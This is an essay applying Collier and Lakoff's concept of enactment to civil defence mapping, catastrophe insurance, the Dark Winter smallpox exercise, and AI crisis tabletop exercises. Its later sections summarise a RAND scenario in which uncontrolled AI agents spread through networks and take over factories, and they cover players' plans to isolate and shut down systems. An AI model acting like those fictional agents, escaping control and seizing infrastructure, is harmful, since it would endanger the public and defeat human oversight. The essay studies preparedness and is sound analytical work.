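# Enactment and preparedness: Collier and Lakoff's account of catastrophe exercises, applied to AI crisis exercises

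## Enactment: knowing a disaster that is not in the records

In the social study of risk, enactment means knowledge of a possible catastrophe gained by modelling the event or acting it out, where past cases are too few for statistical estimates. The social scientist Stephen Collier described the idea in *Enacting catastrophe* (2008), an article on how American experts have tried to estimate disasters that had not happened yet. He and his frequent co-author Andrew Lakoff have placed it in a wider history of "vital systems security", their name for protecting the power, water, transport and other systems on which collective life depends. Such methods range from Cold War damage maps to the exercises in which people now work through crises involving AI.

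Car crashes are common and mostly unconnected with one another, so an insurer with enough of them on file can estimate how likely a given driver is to crash next year and what the crash will cost, and set a premium accordingly. Ian Gray (2020), in *Damage Functions*, an essay on insurers and the data they collect about buildings, puts burglary and cancer in the same class. This kind of knowledge is archival-statistical, meaning that it comes from records of many past events and relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent cases settles near the underlying rate. Enactment is needed for events that have no such records, such as an atomic attack on an American city or a new kind of terrorist attack.

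Collier calls enactment "a significant new form of knowledge about collective life" and contrasts it with familiar "social" knowledge, roughly the statistics of populations. He traces it through US civil defence planning in the late 1940s, the modelling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and terrorism risk assessment at the time he was writing. In all three, experts estimate how likely a catastrophe is and what it would do. The word also covers rehearsal by people, as when *The myth of preparedness*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, uses "enactment-knowledge" for the continual rehearsal of a performance still to come.

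People often use the names for such rehearsals loosely. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion among participants who play decision-makers in an unfolding fictional crisis. In a wargame, the choices of opposing or competing players change what happens next, so even the organisers don't know the course of the game beforehand. Scenario planning means building several contrasting futures and checking plans against each, with or without players. None of these methods requires anyone to state a probability, and neither did the civil defence work with which Collier's history begins.

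### Rings on a city map

In the early 1950s the Federal Civil Defense Administration, which prepared American cities for attack, needed a way of estimating damage that part-time local staff could manage. Arthur Cozzens, the agency's urban geographer, described the procedure in *Estimating Damage and Casualties from Atomic Bomb Attack*, a paper he read in Washington in January 1952. Local planners first map each critical feature of the city, such as its daytime population or its fire stations, on a separate sheet. On tracing paper or clear acetate, they then draw concentric circles for a bomb of a given size, to the scale of the map. They lay this sheet over the map with its centre on an assumed "ground zero", the point directly below the explosion. They assume that whatever lies inside a ring suffers the damage assigned to that ring.

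According to Cozzens, a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would destroy average buildings within half a mile of ground zero and damage beyond repair those between half a mile and one mile away. For another half mile or so, occupants would have to move out during repairs. A bomb eight times as powerful would only double these distances, and so quadruple the area of ruin, because the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy released. The Federal Civil Defense Administration's *Civil Defense Urban Analysis*, a manual of July 1953, inferred that an enemy might do more harm with two smaller bombs, properly spaced, than with one large one.

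To estimate casualties, the planner began with a dot map of the population at a particular hour and drew over it a grid of triangles, two miles to a side, forming a hexagon around the centre of population. He then assumed an explosion at each intersection, estimated the dead for each, and joined points of equal value with smooth lines, as on a contour map. After a real attack, staff would need only the bomb's size and ground zero to estimate the dead. If ground zero lay on the line marked 12, the estimate was 120,000. Repeating the exercise for "relief cases", meaning uninjured people who would need food and housing, gave a less obvious result, which no American city's records could have shown. The number of relief cases was highest when the bomb fell some way from the centre of population, because most people who survive without a home live in the outer rings.

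The maps also changed which features of a city planners treated as important. The 1953 manual lists 48 urban features for study, among them bridges, hospitals, zoos, used-car lots and the distribution of children under five. Planners mapped a hotel as a possible hospital and a park as a firebreak. They were to consider what each lost building did as well as how many were lost, since a single police station might house all the police broadcasting equipment.

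An enactment of this kind has three parts: a model of the event (a bomb of a certain power at a certain point), an inventory of what is exposed to it (the maps), and a measure of vulnerability, which states how much harm a given force does to a given thing (the rings). They are best kept separate because each can be wrong independently of the others. The vulnerability figures, for example, were based on records, but of only two attacks, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Cozzens warned that the casualty percentages from those attacks did not apply directly to American cities, where the buildings were different and people would presumably take shelter. The Federal Civil Defense Administration considered blast damage reasonably predictable but fire damage much less so. For fire, it used the rule of thumb that great fires were possible wherever buildings covered more than 20 per cent of the ground over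 at least a square mile.

Planners assumed the attack would happen, and the procedure gave no estimate of how likely it was. To choose a target as the enemy would, they slid the transparent sheet over the map of industrial plants until its rings covered as many as possible, then picked an aiming point between the factories and the centre of population. The manual also asked them to test a few random points, in case a bomb that missed would cause worse trouble than one that hit.

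By the mid-1950s, computers were doing much of the drawing once done by hand. According to *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, an essay in Limn on planning for thermonuclear war, the Office of Defense Mobilization held on tape the location, shipments and employment of some 20,000 manufacturing plants, together with the 400 largest power stations and the population of 25,000 places. Its staff used this inventory to compute the damage, radioactive contamination and casualties from hypothetical attacks. Arthur Flemming, who headed the office, admitted that they could estimate the destruction of factories but not the loss of production, because a finished product depends on a long chain of suppliers and the tapes did not yet record those chains.

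### From invented storms to insurance prices

To set a price, an insurer needs to estimate how often damage will occur as well as how severe it will be, but records of hurricanes and earthquakes are sparse. As early as the 1960s, Don Friedman, director of research at the insurer Travelers, proposed that computer simulation could fill the gap. Gray (2021) recounts this proposal in *Hazardous simulations*, a study of hurricane insurance that draws on 27 interviews with people in the industry. Friedman wrote of "elements-at-risk", the catalogue of buildings that an insurer covers, and their "vulnerability relationships", which link the force of the wind to the share of a building it destroys. These correspond to the civil defence planners' inventory and rings.

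An invented example shows what the probabilities add. A coastal town has $2 billion of housing and has gone 30 years without a storm. Its own record, read literally, gives an expected loss of zero. Suppose a modeller puts the yearly chance of a storm costing $100 million at 1 per cent, and of one costing $800 million at 0.2 per cent. The expected yearly loss is then

0.01 × $100 million + 0.002 × $800 million = $1 million + $1.6 million = $2.6 million.

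Spread over the housing, the expected loss comes to $1.30 for every $1,000 of value, or $390 a year on a house worth $300,000, before the insurer's costs and profit. The lack of either storm in the record is no evidence against the model, because if the chance of either is 1.2 per cent a year, the town has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing neither in 30 years. For the same reason, the modeller can hardly use the record to correct the estimates. If the chance of the larger storm were doubled to 0.4 per cent, the expected loss would rise to $4.2 million, but the chance of 30 years without either storm would only fall to about 66 per cent. Without any probabilities, the modeller would have only the damage figures, $100 million and $800 million. The town could use those to decide how many hospital beds or pumps it would need, but an insurer couldn't use them to set a premium. Civil defence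 planners likewise had damage estimates without probabilities.

The commercial version appeared in the 1980s. Karen Clark, who had worked as a research engineer for an insurer, presented a method to American actuaries in 1986 and later founded the first catastrophe-modelling firm, Applied Insurance Research (AIR). Fewer than two hundred hurricanes in the historical record had struck the US coast. Clark took the main properties of those storms, such as central pressure, forward speed, track and the radius of the strongest winds, drew random values for each, and combined them into tens of thousands of plausible "synthetic" storms that had never happened. In the models that followed, as Gray describes them, a hazard module generates the storms and sends them across a simulated ocean, where many never reach land. A damage module holds the buildings, coded by location, height, use, material and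 year of construction, and applies to each a "damage function", an equation that converts wind speed into a percentage of destruction. A financial module converts the destruction into dollars.

The result is a curve giving, for every size of loss, the chance that a year's loss will exceed it. Insurers take two figures from it. One is the average annual loss, $2.6 million in the example, which they use in setting premiums. The other is the probable maximum loss, the damage from an event with some small stated chance in any year, often 0.4 per cent or "1 in 250 years". This figure helps them decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. In the invented town the 1-in-250-year loss is $100 million and the 1-in-500-year loss is $800 million, so an insurer that chooses to prepare for the rarer event has to plan for a loss eight times as large.

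Insurers at first saw little need for catastrophe models. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and bankrupted 11 insurers that had underestimated their exposure, leaving some 16,000 homeowners with $465 million in unpaid claims. Before the storm made landfall, AIR's model had estimated the damage at $13 billion, which was close to the actual figure. According to Gray, the models then gave insurers, reinsurers and state regulators a common figure to argue from. Coastal premiums rose with broad agreement, and reinsurers that had been reluctant to enter the Florida market came back.

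Catastrophe models combine statistics with enactment. Their synthetic storms start from measurements of real ones, and actuaries receive the output as ordinary probabilities. This history counts against a common account of Collier's idea, in which enactment has replaced statistics. *The myth of preparedness*, for example, describes archival knowledge as "replaced" by rehearsal. Insurers also use enactment to price hurricane cover, so it is not limited to disasters that insurance cannot handle. Andrew Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, ties preparedness to threats whose probability nobody can calculate, which describes civil defence well but not hurricane insurance.

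The real storms of 2004 and 2005 then exposed errors in the models, mostly in their inventories of buildings. Total losses fell within the expected range, but in some coastal counties the models missed between 30 and 60 per cent of the damage because the data on buildings were poor. Modellers afterwards wrote new damage functions for riverboat casinos and gas stations, which had fared far worse than the simulations predicted.

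### Terrorism and the federal budget

Collier's last case, still taking shape when he wrote, was the assessment of terrorism risk and a proposal to use it in distributing federal money. The inventory and vulnerability figures present no special difficulty, since a bomb does much the same damage to an office block whoever plants it. The event is harder to assess. Unlike a storm, a terrorist may well choose a target because others are better protected, so past attacks are a doubtful guide to the next one, even where there have been several.

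Civil defence planners had faced the same difficulty and assumed the worst attack they could think of. That works for planning within one city, but it is a poor basis for dividing a fixed sum among many. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack would cause $10 billion of damage in one city and $2 billion in another. Based on damage alone, the first should get five times as much money as the second. But if analysts judge the second city ten times as likely to be attacked, it should get twice as much as the first. The allocation depends heavily on the relative likelihood of attack, and there are hardly any records from which to estimate it.

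Such a ratio can come from organised expert opinion. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, and its members revise their answers until they converge. RAND used the method to estimate which American cities the Soviet Union was most likely to strike, and Gray notes that it has since been used to price commercial terrorism insurance. The resulting figure can go into the same formula as a storm frequency, though it is based on the panel's judgement.

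### The argument with "risk society"

Collier wrote this partly as a reply to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose *Risk Society* appeared in German in 1986. Beck began with industrial societies, where workplace injuries and accidental deaths occur regularly enough across a population that insurers could calculate them and spread their cost over a large group of workers or citizens. The French scholar François Ewald has studied the same arrangement as a foundation of the welfare state. Beck argued that later modernity produces different hazards, such as nuclear accidents and ecological disasters, which are too rare for anyone to calculate and too far-reaching for any group to share the cost. Private insurers would therefore refuse to cover them, and the limit of insurance would mark the point at which a society had become a risk society.

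Scholars raised two main objections, one about the facts and the other about the inference. First, insurers had gone on to cover many catastrophes, as Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen (2021) recall in *Climate change and insurance*. Second, Ewald, like others after him, had treated insurance as a combination of techniques, so the failure of one need not end insurance. Collier's 2008 argument belongs with the second objection. He argued that an archive too thin for statistics does not necessarily leave experts with guesswork. He held that the new methods are coherent forms of knowledge with a traceable history, not merely "idiosyncratic or subjective". In a passage that Deville and Guggenheim (2017) quote in *From preparedness to risk*, he urged scholars to study how risks that look uncertain from one point of view are "already being known and assessed using other approaches".

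This seems right as far as it goes, but the ring method may be coherent and still badly wrong. It is coherent in that a second planner with the same maps and the same bomb will get the same answer, and a critic can say which assumption he disputes. Deville and Guggenheim describe the Swiss shelter programme of the 1960s, whose designers had to decide what size of weapon to plan for, at what height it would explode and how far away. From these choices they concluded that shelters costing about 1,000 francs a head would cut casualties to a tenth. Switzerland later built places for around 95 per cent of its people, but the casualty estimate has never been tested in a war.

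In 2009 Beck conceded that private insurance can extend to catastrophes, but he expected the cover to be selective and fragile. He pointed out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers offered terrorism cover only once the government backed them. Collier and colleagues now find his call to study the simultaneous growth and collapse of private insurance "particularly apt". They add that virtually all catastrophe insurance involves the state in some way, which makes what private insurers can calculate less decisive than either side had supposed.

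Events in Florida support this. After the 2005 season, the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) stopped using the average of the whole storm record as its main guide to future risk, on the ground that hurricanes come in active and quiet periods and that the climate was changing. It asked a panel of climate experts to weigh 13 factors that drive hurricanes, and its new model raised the estimated risk to the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for 2006 to 2010 by 21 to 40 per cent. RMS argued that the old prices were too low and would leave taxpayers to pay for under-insured houses on the shore. Two national consumer groups replied that insurers had won support for the models after Hurricane Andrew by promising stable prices based on very long averages, and that a five-year forecast by a small panel broke that promise. Regulators refused to let insurers use the model to set homeowners' premiums.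 Gray concludes that such disputes are to some extent separate from the soundness of the calculation. They concern who should bear the cost of a higher estimate, and many of the people facing that cost had bought houses on the coast when insurance was cheap.

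## Vital systems security and the rise of the preparedness exercise

The models that Florida's insurers and regulators fought over estimate the cost of damage to buildings. A hurricane also cuts off power, water and fuel from people whose houses are still standing, and Collier's work with Lakoff is mostly about this kind of harm. *Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff, 2015) begins in the early twentieth century, when planners recognised how much collective life had come to depend on interlinked systems such as transport, electricity and water. Their later book, *The Government of Emergency* (2021), follows experts in obscure American government offices through the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War, as they came to see the whole nation as a collection of such systems. Vital systems security covers sudden disruption from any cause and includes keeping the systems working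 in an emergency.

Governments had long pursued security in two other senses, which Lakoff describes in an essay on Hurricane Katrina for the Social Science Research Council. National security means defending territory against outside enemies, with tools such as weapons and intelligence services. Population security means improving a population's health and welfare by acting on its regular risks. Officials count illnesses, accidents and deaths over many years, find stable rates, and respond with public health programmes, pensions or safety rules. Archival-statistical knowledge suits this work. Vital systems security borrows from both traditions, but it protects systems such as the power grid and hospitals, and its planners worry about rare events.

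The COVID-19 pandemic showed the difference. In *Succeeding through Failure*, an interview with Joanne Nucho about the 2021 book, Lakoff said that officials closed schools and businesses early on to spread cases out over time so that hospitals could cope, not to reduce the total number of cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a town will each need a hospital bed for a week. The town needs 200 beds if they fall ill evenly over five weeks but only 50 if they fall ill evenly over twenty, although the health statistics would show 1,000 patients in both cases.

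Collier and Lakoff call this kind of government "reflexive biopolitics". Biopolitics, a term they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault, is government concerned with the life and health of a population. It becomes reflexive when it deals with dangers that modernisation itself has produced. Piped water and reliable electricity made cities healthier and richer, but a city that depends on them can lose them in an afternoon. The idea comes from Beck, who stressed the failure of insurance. Collier and Lakoff ask whether governments have since found other tools. Lakoff told Nucho that it "remains to be seen" whether these are good enough.

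### A dry dock and its power plant

One of these tools appeared in a House of Representatives committee's 1956 hearings on civil defence. Walmer Strope, an analyst at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory, described a hypothetical dry dock for repairing ships that could withstand a blast pressure of 50 pounds per square inch. The dock drew its electricity from a nearby power plant that could withstand only 5. According to the essay in Limn, Strope called the dock's greater protection "useless".

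A system that needs every one of its parts fails at the pressure that destroys the weakest. Here the dock can withstand 50 and the power plant 5, so the system fails at 5. Strengthening the dock to 100 would not change that figure. Adding a second power plant that could withstand 20 would raise it to 20, because the dock needs only one of the two plants. Planners could therefore gain more from adding a spare than from strengthening existing parts. The US Air Force had come across the same point as an attacker. After the Second World War, it investigated why German weapons production had held up under massive bombing and found that German industry had spare capacity and could substitute one input for another.

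In its report, the committee proposed extending this "weak-link" analysis from single plants to whole target areas, and eventually to the nation. In 1960 the Stanford Research Institute, under contract to the federal civil defence agency, studied the country's petroleum pipelines as one network of pipes, pumps, tanks and controls. Its analysts assessed how vulnerable each component was and how losing one or more would affect the whole system. They also considered how damage to the oil system would affect the electricity system, and vice versa, since pumps may need electricity and some power stations burn oil.

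PARM, short for Program Analysis for Resource Management, was larger still. The National Planning Association built this computer program for the same agency to model how a nuclear attack would affect the thousands of linked activities that made up the US economy. Mobilisation planners had already used matrix algebra to describe an economy as activities that each need the output of others. If an attack spared 80 per cent of the steelworks but only 30 per cent of the electricity supply, steel output would fall to 30 per cent of its old level, assuming that a ton of steel always takes the same amount of power and every industry gets its usual share. Counting only the surviving steelworks would have given an estimate of 80 per cent. Flemming's office had been unable to estimate this kind of loss.

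Someone would still have to decide which industries got the power. William Stead, a consultant, told the committee in 1956 that officials needed to learn how to manage a "severely damaged economy". They could use a model to estimate what they would have left, but not to find out whether they would agree on who should get it.

### Preparing for what nobody can prevent

Lakoff's 2007 article ties preparedness to threats that could be catastrophic but whose risk insurers cannot calculate, and smallpox was such a threat. At a meeting in 1999, American biodefence specialists agreed unanimously that it was the main biological threat, although Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who had directed the campaign to eradicate the disease, thought an attack unlikely. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* (2017) that the specialists based their judgement on how deadly and contagious the virus was and how vulnerable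 Americans had become since routine vaccination ended in 1972.

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson distinguishes preparedness from two other ways of acting on an uncertain disaster by when people intervene. Precaution applies to a threat that people have identified but that science has not settled, and the aim is to halt it before the damage becomes irreversible. His example is carbon offsets, in which emission cuts in one place compensate for excess emissions in another. Preemption means acting before a definite threat has formed, as the United States did by invading Iraq in 2003, and Anderson notes that the action may itself produce new threats. In preparedness, planners assume that the event will happen anyway. After the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, for example, British planners developed rest centres and evacuation points for people, and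 back-up communication systems in anonymous industrial units for businesses.

Because preparedness deals with consequences, the same arrangements can serve for disasters with many different causes. The Carter administration applied this principle when it founded the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handled floods, industrial accidents and enemy attacks together because they all require early warning, coordination and public communication. By 2005 the Department of Homeland Security was planning around 15 scenarios, including an anthrax attack, a nuclear detonation and, as Scenario 10, a major hurricane. The hurricane scenario already existed when Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, so a failure of imagination can hardly explain the poor response.

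Scenarios of this sort go back to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND during the Cold War. American doctrine held that deterrence would work only if the enemy believed the United States had concrete plans to fight a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. To make such planning possible, Kahn drew up imagined wars and played them out as simulations, looking for present weaknesses that a government programme could reduce. In RAND's political exercises of the 1960s, people playing American leaders faced a "red team" that played the adversary.

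Role players make the decisions that a damage model leaves out, and they learn what it is like to decide with too little time and information. In *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared* (2008), Lakoff also describes a political function of exercises, which is "to authorize knowledge claims in the absence of actual events". People who have sat through a simulated epidemic can testify about it almost as witnesses.

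### Dark Winter

His main example took place on June 22 and 23, 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. John Hamre, who directed the Center for Strategic and International Studies, conceived the exercise. Its principal designers included Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of the biodefence centre that Henderson had founded at Johns Hopkins University. Twelve people with experience of high office played the National Security Council. According to *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the former senator Sam Nunn played the president and James Woolsey, who had once run the CIA, played its director. Frank Keating played the governor of Oklahoma, the office he held at the time. Five journalists questioned the president at a mock press conference.

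Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise because nobody played the terrorists, although its organisers also called it a war game. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes how the controllers still worked the players' choices into the story as far as possible.

The council met three times in a scenario spanning about two weeks. At the first meeting the players learned of smallpox in Oklahoma City, presumably the work of terrorists. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, Keating asked for assurances that all 3.5 million Oklahomans would be vaccinated within 72 hours, which would have used more than a quarter of the supply. By the second meeting 1.25 million doses remained, and there was violence in some areas over who got them. One player urged the president to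 take control of the National Guard, and a governor objected. The attorney general replied that Appomattox, where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865, had settled the matter. By the end the vaccine had run out, more than 1,000 people were dead and the disease had reached 25 states and 15 other countries.

No decision open to the players could have averted the disaster. The designers had studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks, whose transmission rates varied widely, and based the scenario on the one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff writes that they chose it because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett objects that the designers ignored the social conditions of the Yugoslav epidemic, which mainly struck marginalised Kosovan Albanians who had little public health provision.

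Small differences in the transmission rate have large effects. The organisers cite European data in which one victim could infect 10 to 20 others. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001), written mostly by researchers at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses a rate of 3. Starting from 100 cases, without intervention, the third round of new infections would be 2,700 people at a rate of 3 and 100,000 at a rate of 10. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that vaccination combined with quarantine could stop their outbreak within a year, at about 4,200 cases. At the median of 2,155 doses per case used in past outbreaks, that would take about nine million doses, fewer than the 12 million Nunn's council began with. The comparison is rough, because the two attacks differed in other ways, but whether the council's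 doses would run out clearly depended on an assumption that the designers had chosen because it led to a bad outcome.

An exercise can be used to find gaps in a response or to persuade leaders that a threat is serious, and Dark Winter was better suited to persuasion. Its designers wanted to shock influential people in Washington, and O'Toole told Pitt Med that it had "succeeded magnificently". The players did run into real gaps, such as too little vaccine, no quick way to track the outbreak and no joint federal and state plans. But specialists had already identified all of these, and the designers built the exercise to draw attention to them. An exercise can reveal a gap that nobody knew about only if it can surprise its designers. Hamre did report one surprise. He told Congress that he had expected to spend the time on "the mechanisms of government", but that the players had ended up asking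 how to save American democracy.

Dark Winter was slow to persuade people. Nunn testified in July, and the organisers showed a video of the exercise at a congressional hearing, but Pitt Med reports that relatively few people heard about it that summer and most who did were not terribly alarmed. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, and within a week of the briefing the government had ordered new vaccine. The stock later reached 300 million doses. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the exercise, because the CDC had already contracted for 40 million doses, and the hijackings and the anthrax letters that followed were probably more persuasive than the video.

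The government also paid for more exercises, including a national public health programme that RAND ran for the CDC. Yet *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) cites assessments of the American response to Ebola in 2014–2016 that concluded the country still had not learned the lessons of Dark Winter. Lakoff told Nucho that preparedness "succeeds even when it fails", because officials who see preparedness fail tend to invest in more of it.

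### Emergency government without emergency powers

The dispute over the National Guard bears on a wider argument about how emergencies affect constitutional government. According to Adey, Anderson and Graham in *Governing Emergencies*, the claim that "the state of exception has become the rule" dominated critical writing after the "war on terror". The claim draws on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, and its proponents hold that governments now routinely use powers meant only for extreme cases.

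Collier and Lakoff argue that vital systems security "does not require recourse to extraordinary executive powers". Officials reduce vulnerabilities and close gaps in advance, then manage emergencies with the existing tools of normal government. American reformers of the 1920s and 1930s wanted an executive that could act fast in a war or an economic crisis without undermining constitutional norms, and they built the means to do so into ordinary procedures. *Distributed preparedness* (Collier and Lakoff, 2008) shows that civil defence planners of the early Cold War also tried to limit federal intervention in local life. The result was a small federal office that helps other agencies plan and coordinate but has little operational capacity of its own.

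Their claim is convincing for stockpiles, spare capacity and agreements about who does what, but less convincing for a crisis that overwhelms the preparations. Nunn's council was discussing the use of troops to enforce quarantine because the vaccine was running out, and a larger stockpile might have made that discussion unnecessary. Another weakness, which Lakoff himself points out, is that the reformers did not foresee how far the public would lose trust in government expertise. That distrust would matter in a smallpox outbreak. O'Toole and colleagues concluded that ending one depends on what individual citizens do, and that leaders would need their sustained cooperation.

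## AI crisis exercises read as enactment

Officials, researchers and companies now rehearse AI crises much as Nunn's council rehearsed smallpox. Neither Collier nor Lakoff appears to have written about these exercises, and nobody else seems to have read them as enactment, so that interpretation is this report's own. The organisers speak of games, scenarios and preparedness.

Enactment fits AI crisis exercises because no government has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the next one. Civil defence planners also lacked such a record, but they had a model of the event, an inventory of what was exposed to it and a measure of vulnerability. Most AI exercises model the event in detail but include very little on exposure or vulnerability, and much of what their players ask for is information that an inventory would contain.

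RAND, where Kahn once played out imagined wars, runs a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task as well as a person, though experts disagree on the definition. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier uses of the format, "The Day After." Researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation, then ran it six times in the first half of 1995 on a fictional conflict with Iran.

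By October 2025 the AGI series had reached 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND, who describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND chose this approach because the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Policy is more likely to develop through crises, and a government can at least prepare for those, which is preparedness in Lakoff's sense.

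### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials.

The players formed a Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council, and a facilitator chaired it as National Security Advisor. Each player represented a department but didn't have to imitate anyone who had led it. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, but players were to assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points had otherwise hardly changed. In effect, the players' own knowledge of the United States served as the inventory.

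In the first turn the committee learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack. The options included taking military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems. In the second turn, a week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

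All four groups found that their response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while also asking for its help.

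This qualifies the principle behind the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that the same arrangements can serve for disasters with many different causes. The players found it worth protecting systems whoever was to blame, for example by hardening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But the principle didn't help them with diplomacy or retaliation, which depended on the cause.

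Players disagreed most openly about what civilians should do. In the two groups that discussed this, some members wanted civilians to help as in civil defence, perhaps by destroying machines that might turn dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery, and neither group settled the matter. Every group wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

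Smith and colleagues list the capabilities that players wanted and thought the government lacked:

- a fast way to analyse AI models and trace an attack to its source, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts;
- a way to shut down selected machines and networks, which would need the cooperation of the firms that make and run them;
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care;
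- communications that the agents had not compromised, a point raised in one group;
- a back channel to China, set up beforehand, for dealing with a rogue AI.

Several of these requests concern the inventory and the measure of vulnerability. Players wanted to shut down the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which ones were in use, which were most vulnerable or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown. When they needed a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical sectors, which are too broad to identify, for example, which pumping station to disconnect. Cozzens had local staff map the fire stations before they drew any rings, but the RAND players discovered that they had no such inventory only after they were given the attack.

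RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a means of rapid attribution or assuming better-protected infrastructure. Similarly, a catastrophe modeller might recalculate a storm's losses assuming stronger roofs. The modeller can hold everything else constant, but RAND can't, because a new group of players may decide differently for reasons unrelated to the change.

### Other crises in the same format

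RAND has used the two-turn format for very different events. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A US company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. No system breaks down in this scenario. Over six runs, players struggled to judge whether these technical claims were true. Those who most feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

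*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, that come closest to Dark Winter. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. But their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural epidemic. AI is a new cause, but health officials already have inventories of hospitals, vaccines and laboratories for this kind of emergency.

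The European exercises were about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for large-scale attacks. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run.

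The second turn was harder because the government lost its leverage. Ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, although that meant admitting a failure and harming a company they had promoted, but once people had copies of the rival model, there was no single company to press. The Americans in Robot Insurgency had argued about who was attacking them, while the Europeans debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. The Europeans also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They had to rely on what the model's developer chose to tell them about its risks. Shamir and colleagues therefore describe governments that have neither an inventory nor an independent way to check the event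 model.

Economic disruption is a less obvious subject for a crisis exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very fast, which could overwhelm existing safety nets.

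Unemployment insurance relies on archival-statistical knowledge, and an invented example shows how it could fail. Suppose 100 million workers each pay $300 a year into a fund. That raises $30 billion, enough to pay $10,000 each to 3 million unemployed people. If AI then displaces 12 million of those workers, there are 15 million claims costing $150 billion, while the remaining 88 million workers pay in only $26.4 billion. The fund could survive a steady flow of people losing jobs for unrelated reasons, but not a single cause that puts so many out of work at once. Beck thought catastrophes of this kind marked the limit of private insurance, but in this example the insurer at risk is the state.

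### A race between four teams

RAND wrote both turns of Robot Insurgency beforehand, so the agents are out of control in the second turn whatever the committee recommends in the first. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, players' choices determine what happens next. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but by the usual distinction the effect of players' choices makes it a wargame.

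Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

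A team that deploys such an AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe result is enough to prevent a good outcome. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent with one system but only about 51 per cent with three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Several teams often reached this stage in the same final turn.

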